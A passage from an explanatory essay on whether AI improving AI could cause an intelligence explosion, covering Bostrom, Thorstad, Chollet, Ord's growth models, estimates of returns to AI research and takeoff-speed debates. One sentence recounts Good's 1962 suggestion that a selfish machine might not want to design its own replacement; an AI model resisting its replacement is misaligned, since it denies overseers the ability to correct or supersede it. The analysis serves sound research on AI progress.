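The table counts generations, not years. At one generation a year, 144 generations take 144 years, while at one a week they take less than three years. The next section covers generation time and the measured returns to research.

### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) replaces separate generations with a continuous rate, which Thorstad summarises as a ratio:

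rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the system does the designing, so design effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

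Bostrom makes the last of these assumptions in his model. In his example, outside designers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system at first contributes as much design effort as they do. Its intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

He used Moore's law to argue that recalcitrance would fall. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same effort, so the effort per unit of capacity halves. Thorstad objected that capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to double the capacity of computer chips grew eighteenfold.

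The eighteenfold figure is weaker evidence than Thorstad believed. It measures effort per doubling, while recalcitrance is effort per unit. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years over that period, growing about three-millionfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. That is less than Bostrom assumed, but still a steep fall. Thorstad's other objection, that a transistor is not a unit of intelligence, is more serious.

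Bostrom also gave five more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. They included faster hardware, larger collections of text to learn from and a single clever software insight. Thorstad found some of these plausible but too small to cause an explosion, and considered the others to be restatements of the original hope. He remarked, for example, that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that it has taken humanity only so far. (No single person has read it, though, which weakens the comparison.)

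### Reasons to expect growth to slow

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded people's by as much as people's exceeds that of mice. He considers this so implausible initially that its defenders must provide many excellent reasons for it, and he gives four more reasons for doubt. Vinge saw no reason why progress should not continue, which put the burden of proof on sceptics. Thorstad's view of the burden is more reasonable for a claim about growth over many orders of magnitude, since growth that accelerates for a while often levels off, as world population has begun to do.

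Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. Anglers catch the slow fish near the surface first, and each later catch takes longer. Better anglers would face the same problem, because the easy fish would still run out. He accepts that AI might cope better than people with large amounts of knowledge, but expects it to run out of easy discoveries too.

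However, more and better researchers can still make discoveries faster even as each discovery gets harder. Thorstad notes that some models used to argue for a singularity already include falling research productivity. The dispute is therefore over whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries.

A third reason is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole computation becomes at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. This is a strong argument against an explosion within days but a weaker one against an explosion over decades, because such a bottleneck limits the speed of progress and not the level it finally reaches. Even a tenfold speedup in research would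 fit a century's work into a decade.

Fourth, physical limits stop most rapid growth. Chips overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms across. Chalmers accepted that physical limits exist but saw little reason to think that human thought was close to them, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the upper bound. Good had suggested in 1962 that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that does not apply to data centres.

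### Is intelligence one quantity?

Thorstad's last reason is that computers have grown in intelligence much more slowly than in power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, which found that performance in each field improved only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which few people would accept.

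How much this shows depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go players are ranked by Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the true measure of chess ability, let alone intelligence.

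Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He conceded that for any measure on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they are a poor guide to whether one superhuman system is twice as intelligent as another.

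Thorstad asks defenders of the argument for a measure that grows exponentially, and for an explanation of why an increase in it would mean a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI. The length of task that an AI system can complete, covered in a later section, could be such a measure, but it doesn't by itself provide the explanation.

Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in an article on the website of IEET, a think tank for emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published version defines them, but only by comparison with human intelligence, so it still needs a way to make that comparison.

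Chalmers also offered a version of the argument that uses two abilities, *G* and *H*, instead of intelligence. *G* might be programming ability, and *H* some kind of reasoning that people care about. If a system with more *G* is at least proportionately better at building systems with *G*, then *G* explodes. If a large enough increase in *G* always brings some increase in *H*, then *H* explodes too.

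This answers the critics who deny that general intelligence exists, but it requires the proportionality thesis to hold for programming, and separate evidence that programming ability is linked to each of the other abilities. Chalmers found such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. An AI might become extraordinarily good at writing AI software and remain mediocre at running a hospital. That would still be a kind of explosion, but it would be much less likely to create a new stage of society.

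### Brains and civilisations

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He held that the environment rather than the brain currently limits what people can do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces the essay's main points. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to keep growing along with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

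*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked believers for treating intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this described humans well from a chimpanzee's point of view. He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have magic by the standards of 1517.

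Chollet's two examples support different conclusions. The chimpanzee example shows that brains matter, since chimpanzees have different brains from people and no amount of human culture would enable one to work as an engineer. But people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017. The difference between their societies came from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet argues.

Yudkowsky also mentioned that computers had recently improved at Go very quickly without any program that redesigned itself. This shows that fast gains in ability don't require recursive self-improvement. Go is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can simulate the whole game and never has to wait for results from the outside world.

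The weakest part of Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, was its mathematical argument. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described as the trivial statement that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. A commenter in a forum discussion of the essay pointed out that the theorem matters only where all data are equally likely, which does not seem to be true of the physical universe.

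The argument about culture is better, but it does not show that people have a permanent advantage. Machines can learn from human civilisation and could build up shared knowledge of their own. Good already expected linked machines to work together better than human committees, which have to communicate through speech, a slower medium. Where progress depends on a clinical trial or a harvest, the environment that Chollet emphasises becomes another of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes, and faster communication would not remove it.

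### Limited and unlimited explosions

Chalmers described how an explosion could become infinite. If designers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, and are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Speed then follows a hyperbolic curve and becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers immediately added that the laws of physics rule this out. The physical limits Thorstad cites therefore rule out a version of the argument that Chalmers had already given up.

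In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defends the limited form of an intelligence explosion, which requires only a rapid increase to superintelligence, even if the increase stops there. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, likewise require only that self-improvement take machines far beyond human ability.

Thorstad required faster growth for an intelligence explosion than Chalmers did. He calculated that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and used this to show that exponential growth is often too slow to qualify. Chalmers, who allowed decades, would have counted that thousandfold growth as an intelligence explosion.

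To rule out a limited explosion, a critic would have to show that the ceiling is close to human level or that gains shrink very quickly, as in the last row of the table. Thorstad showed neither, and he did not claim that an explosion was physically impossible. His opponents need to show that gains shrink slowly enough for an explosion, and they have not done so. The rate at which gains shrink has to be measured from AI research, because it cannot be worked out from definitions and analogies.

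Even if a chain of successors is possible, it might never be built. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational, with people or AI systems choosing not to build the next system or preventing others from building it. Good had noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, someone asked whether the American government might try to stop such research because of the danger. Most of the cadets and staff thought it would not, because a ban would make a foreign power more likely to build the first AI+.

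## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Whether a chain of AI successors ends in superintelligence or levels off early depends on how quickly the gains shrink. Economists who study research have an equation in which a single exponent determines the answer. Several groups have tried to measure that exponent for AI, and their estimates fall on both sides of the value that separates slowing growth from explosive growth.

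### One equation and its exponent

The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here *A* is a measure of how good AI is, such as the useful work it does per unit of computing power, and *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* is the strength of the feedback. When *A* rises by 1%, progress speeds up by about *r*%.

If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. (The hyperbolic curve in the first section has an *r* of 2.)

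Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.2 this factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes 0.87 years, the one after that takes 0.76 years, and the infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 years in total. For *r* = 0.8 the factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table gives the total number of years in each case.

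| Doublings | Growth in *A* | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 times | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | 424 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

After five doublings, the columns differ by a few years, and after thirty, by centuries.

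### Where the exponent comes from

Most of these models start from a research equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

- *L* is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. People who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. With λ = 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 62% faster.
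- β (beta), which is above 0, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. This is the effect that Thorstad compared to fishing out a pond.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how this changes when AI does the research. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power devoted to AI research and *A* is the research work that each unit of computing power yields. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

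dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If *C* stays constant, δC^λ is just the constant *k*, and *r* = 1 + λ − β.

Growth therefore explodes if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2, and with the values swapped, *r* is 0.8. Thorstad and believers in an explosion disagree about whether research effort would grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries, which in this model means they disagree about whether λ or β is larger.

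In this derivation, *A* is efficiency, so a rise in *A* means that the same chips can run more copies of the same AI. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the result a "labour explosion" and sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the more basic objection that Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than the best AI researcher alive.

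### Faster than exponential, but finite

Ord also questions the assumption that the speed of progress is a power of *A*. If the equation is dA/dt = *A* log *A* instead, the percentage growth rate still rises, so *A* grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite on every date. In equal stretches of time, *A* might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. AI research could follow this curve if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord found that Kurzweil had preferred this form in 2003, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

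Few formulas behave this way if feedback is instantaneous, but feedback in AI research is delayed because a new system cannot help with its successor until it is finished. Ord compares this to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. One full turn of the AI loop, the generation time, can last months or years.

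If each generation takes a fixed time, *A* cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. For example, let *r* = 2 and *k* = 1, and let *A* start at 1. If feedback is instantaneous, *A* reaches infinity after one year. If each system takes a year to build its successor and the gain is *A*², *A* is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three and about 3.3 million after five. It grows faster than any exponential but remains finite. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, such as one second.

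Ord's theorem gives the exact requirements. *A* reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Zeno condition:** the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many turns fit into a finite period.
- **Boundlessness condition:** the gains add up to more than any finite limit.

Turns of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to two years. If the turns instead take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on, their sum grows without limit and the condition fails, although the first million turns take only about 14 years.

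Even very large gains cannot produce a singularity if generation times shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each turn multiplies *A* by 2^*A* but the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* years, so there is no singularity. In another, the *n*th turn adds only 1/*n* to *A* but takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is just short enough for *A* to reach infinity after about a century. If both start at 1, then after four turns, or a little over two years, *A* has more than 600 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. Whether a model has a mathematical singularity is therefore a poor measure of how dramatic an explosion would be.

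### Solomonoff's shrinking generations

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a simple model in 1985 that meets both conditions. As in Chalmers's later example of an infinite explosion, AI speeds up the computers it runs on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

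The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed does not have to double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the time each generation takes still shrinks quickly enough for the total to be finite, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

Ord lists several obstacles to this model, including the growing research effort that faster chips have required. That obstacle is smaller than it looks, because the eighteenfold growth in effort that Thorstad cited is about 14% per doubling of chip capacity. If each doubling of the AI's speed takes 14% more work than the last, the model's end date moves from 4 years to about 4.7.

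The minimum generation time is a much bigger obstacle. A new way to print chips can take decades to design, and a better method for a model's main training takes months. Software that organises how a model works can be changed in seconds, but Ord expects gains from that alone to run out quickly. He considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. When the generation time reaches its minimum, progress is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. It finally levels off at a ceiling, which could come from training data, chips or the type of algorithm, and could be well below the limits of intelligence.

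Measurements over a limited period cannot prove or rule out a singularity unless one already knows the formula that growth will follow. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but *A* would remain finite on every date if growth kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

The choice of scale is less of a problem than Chalmers feared when he conceded that rescaling intelligence could make his argument fail. If a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, although growth that is faster than exponential on the original scale may not be on the logarithmic one. However, an infinite value doesn't always mean unlimited intelligence. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, which could happen on quite narrow tasks.

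Ord does not conclude that the process would be safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would not change the shape of the curve, could be dangerous.

### How quickly research returns diminish

To compare λ with β, economists usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the *return to research*. It is the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The return and the exponent both have a threshold of 1, but they are different numbers. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the return is 1.4. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

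In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published the best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from it that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. This is good evidence that β is above zero. It explains why a fixed number of human researchers would not produce an explosion, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers, whose number rises with *A*, would.

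In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed the same. For language models, they found that the computing power needed to train a system to a given level halved about every eight months. The cost of running one halved about every four months, but part of this came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a halving time of six months for both. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, which they measured by the number of human researchers.

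Algorithms in other fields have improved at very different rates. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image-recognition systems and every 4 months for systems that play Go. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the types had hardly improved in decades. A future AI built on another kind of algorithm might therefore not improve at the pace of language models.

Tadepalli compares his estimate with those of four teams: Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; Ege Erdil and colleagues; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

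| Estimate | Field | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

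Most of these ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown. Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for an explosion. But measuring effort by counting researchers leaves out the computing power they used for experiments, which was also growing. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the return to research labour alone is lower than estimated.

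### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, often at great expense. A million automated researchers with no more chips than before might spend most of their time waiting for results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

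The strength of a computing bottleneck depends on how well clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so laboratories should have shifted strongly towards computing if the two can easily replace each other. The *elasticity of substitution* measures this shift as the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to staff when their relative price changes by 1%.

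In their equations, the value of this elasticity changes the condition for an explosion:

- **Above 1:** researchers can replace experiments, and the exponent remains 1 + λ − β.
- **Exactly 1:** the exponent is 1 + (1 − γ)λ − β, where γ (gamma) is computing's share of research spending.
- **Below 1:** experiments limit progress, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as *A* rises. In that case human researchers could have produced one without AI.

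In a forum discussion, Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024, which makes γ about 0.59. With this value, the exponent in the middle case (λ = 0.7, β = 0.5) falls from 1.2 to 0.79, which changes the result from an explosion to a slowdown.

Whitfill and Wu obtained two contradictory results. When they used total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, well above 1. They then used the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

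The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the ratio changed over time, both results could be wrong. Even the higher result fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, in a check that calculated the price of computing differently.

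Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that AI could run more experiments on the same chips. This depends on small experiments being a good enough guide to large models. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, efficiency gains won't allow more experiments, because they also make the full-sized model larger in effect. Whitfill adds that the elasticity may fall as AI labour becomes abundant, so an explosion could start and later stop.

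### The loop as a product of elasticities

Cunningham and eight fellow economists reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They study the more modest possibility of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing.

One way to model AI improving AI is to draw AI research as a diagram of arrows. One arrow runs from algorithms to AI capability, because better algorithms make AI more capable, and another runs back, because more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.5% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up the discovery of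 better algorithms by 0.8%. The strength of the loop is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, mostly by using up the easy ideas. This adds another elasticity, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. If this elasticity is 0.5, the elasticities add up to 0.9, and progress slows. The acceleration sustains itself when the total is above 1. This total is *r* at a given moment, and it can change as AI improves.

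One reason is that AI may speed up only part of the work, which leaves the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. If training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one, training can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Spurts also end when an algorithm gets close to its limit. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

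They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. The loop needs only the narrow skills that help find better algorithms. AI could become much better at these, and at other tasks with easily checked answers, such as mathematics and coding, while its broader economic usefulness improved slowly. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would change little outside the laboratories by the tests of a successor stage.

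### Nine per cent a point

The group then estimated how strong the loop is now. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on many AI tests that a later section describes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1. To double efficiency again, research effort has to double.
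2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 points of extra capability are enough to double research effort. This works out at about 15% more research productivity per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, or one doubling every 8 points instead of every 4.5. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but is probably getting stronger.

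Even below the threshold, a loop of this strength would, by the same equations, eventually more than double the pace of progress, as long as staff and computing power kept growing.

The paper describes the calculation as very rough, and its weakest number is the fourfold gain. That figure comes from engineers' own estimates, which the paper considers very likely too high, in a report on a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2 to 4% per point. Engineering productivity also differs from total research effort, which includes experiments.

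The 15% threshold is hardly more reliable. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5 times to 10 times a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the development process each estimate covers. At 2.5 times a year, the threshold would rise to about 18%. At 10 times, it would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it.

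Research effort is also uncertain because there are no public figures on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than the assumed tripling, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The figure of 4.5 points per doubling comes from models trained with more computing power, and better algorithms may not have the same effect. The calculation is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for drawing a conclusion.

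### Data, judgement and the remaining human tasks

Data could also hold back the loop. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering seems to bring a one-time gain, but AI might produce other data, for example by designing exercises for its successors. Another team has argued that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data, in which case data would not be a bottleneck.

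Human judgement is harder to measure. If AI can write code and run experiments but cannot tell which ideas are worth pursuing, progress still depends on a limited number of people. METR tested AI agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that AI makes the easy discoveries and then gets stuck.

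Tadepalli's model includes this problem. He separates *efficiency*, the research work that AI does per unit of computing power, from *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the return on each is above 1.

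His estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The capability figure depends on how quickly AI is learning to complete longer tasks. He calculates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work people still do. This assumes that long tasks are as rare in AI research as in METR's test set. Ord notes that the tasks in that set go up to only 16 hours, while a research programme can last years.

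When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that the 49% figure is not a probability, and his model leaves out experiments. His model does not contradict the finding that the loop is currently too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop while people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli calculated long-run growth once AI had taken over nearly all of it.

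His least certain input is the rate at which efficiency grows. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than knowing all his other inputs together. Efficiency more than triples each year according to one of the four sources he combined, but grows only about 9% a year according to another, which counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models.

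## How fast a transition could be

A self-sustaining acceleration could take months or half a century to transform AI, and only the slower version would resemble earlier transitions between ages. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and the factory took several generations. A change over decades would give workers time to retire, schools time to change what they teach, and parliaments time to pass laws. A change over months would reach most people in the middle of a career. It would also leave rivals little time to catch up with the early leader, which matters for the test of who holds power.

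Writers on AI call the speed of this transition *takeoff speed*. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days), measuring each from human-level AI to superintelligence. Others use different start or end points, so two people who both predict a three-year takeoff may expect quite different things.

### Yudkowsky's jump and Hanson's storms

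In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for weeks on a blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" is slang for this kind of rapid self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* argues that the progress of an AI that rewrote its own methods should either peter out quickly or explode. Natural selection improved brains at a roughly steady or rising pace, and human brains, which stayed much the same, then improved knowledge exponentially or faster. The AI would also improve its own ability to make improvements. People could comfortably follow its growth only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, a "keyhole" that Yudkowsky thought the process was unlikely to hit.

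He also pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA with people. A few changes to the brain apparently made humans capable of vastly more, so AI might cross a similar threshold when one last component was added, though he called this only a light suggestion. Computers had also become very fast while nobody knew how to make them think, so the first correct design might have far more hardware available than it needed.

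One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had admitted he could not calculate the path of a takeoff, and so could not rule out one that took six months or longer. Yudkowsky replied that, even without knowing the path, one can estimate how narrow the range of speeds suitable for people is. He argued that most possible speeds are far too fast or too slow for people, just as most of the universe is far too hot or too cold for them.

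But the range of speeds that people could follow looks wider in the equations of the previous section. In that section's example, a thousandfold rise took 20 years on the curve that fades and about six on the one that explodes, and people could follow either for quite a while. The commenter also noted that AI development starts at a human pace, because people do the early work and build the parts, so its speed is not a random draw from all possible speeds. The argument about spare hardware has held up worst over time, since AI companies are always short of chips and now spend enormous sums on them.

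Hanson looked for a precedent. Sets of tools often improve one another, sometimes very fast, but he thought these "storms" of rapid improvement usually ended quickly. He counted at most three in all of history that changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Robin Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's team as a test case for whether a small group could use self-improving tools to leave everyone else behind. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have pulled ahead this way, Engelbart's had an excellent chance, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and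 users, and that such insights leak to competitors.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse helps a programmer without improving the programmer's brain. That distinction is fair, so Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI that can do research. Hanson still better predicted how AI developed over the next eighteen years, with thousands of contributors and several companies close behind one another.

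### Christiano's slow takeoff

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. Anyone could check this definition against economic statistics.

"Slow" is a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano describes. World output now grows by about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double. Even in the boom after the Second World War, it took about fifteen. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that Christiano means a smooth takeoff, which might well finish sooner than an abrupt one because useful AI could speed up research along the way.

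Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled within some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found only two cases, both around the spread of farming. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably made a similar jump at some point in the 6,000 years before that. By this standard, the industrial revolution was a slow takeoff. The two farming-era cases are uncertain because estimates of output in 4000 BC are little more than guesses.

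Christiano's main argument was that people usually build a worse version of a machine before a better one. If the worse version of a very powerful AI is nearly as useful, it will already have transformed the economy by the time the better version arrives. He regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern. He did not think the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans was an exception, because evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, while engineers try to make every AI system useful.

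Yudkowsky was not persuaded when the two debated this in 2021. He thought AI could have a threshold like that of a nuclear reactor, which produces hardly any power when it is just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. He also expected regulation and habit to keep weaker systems out of much of the economy. Cutting vaccine design time from a day to an hour changes little if approval takes months. World output might therefore stay on trend until shortly before the transition.

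This is a strong objection to using output as the measure, but a weaker one to the idea of smooth progress, because a regulator can keep AI out of hospitals without keeping it out of AI laboratories, where the next system would still have useful predecessors. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Davidson's model of 2023

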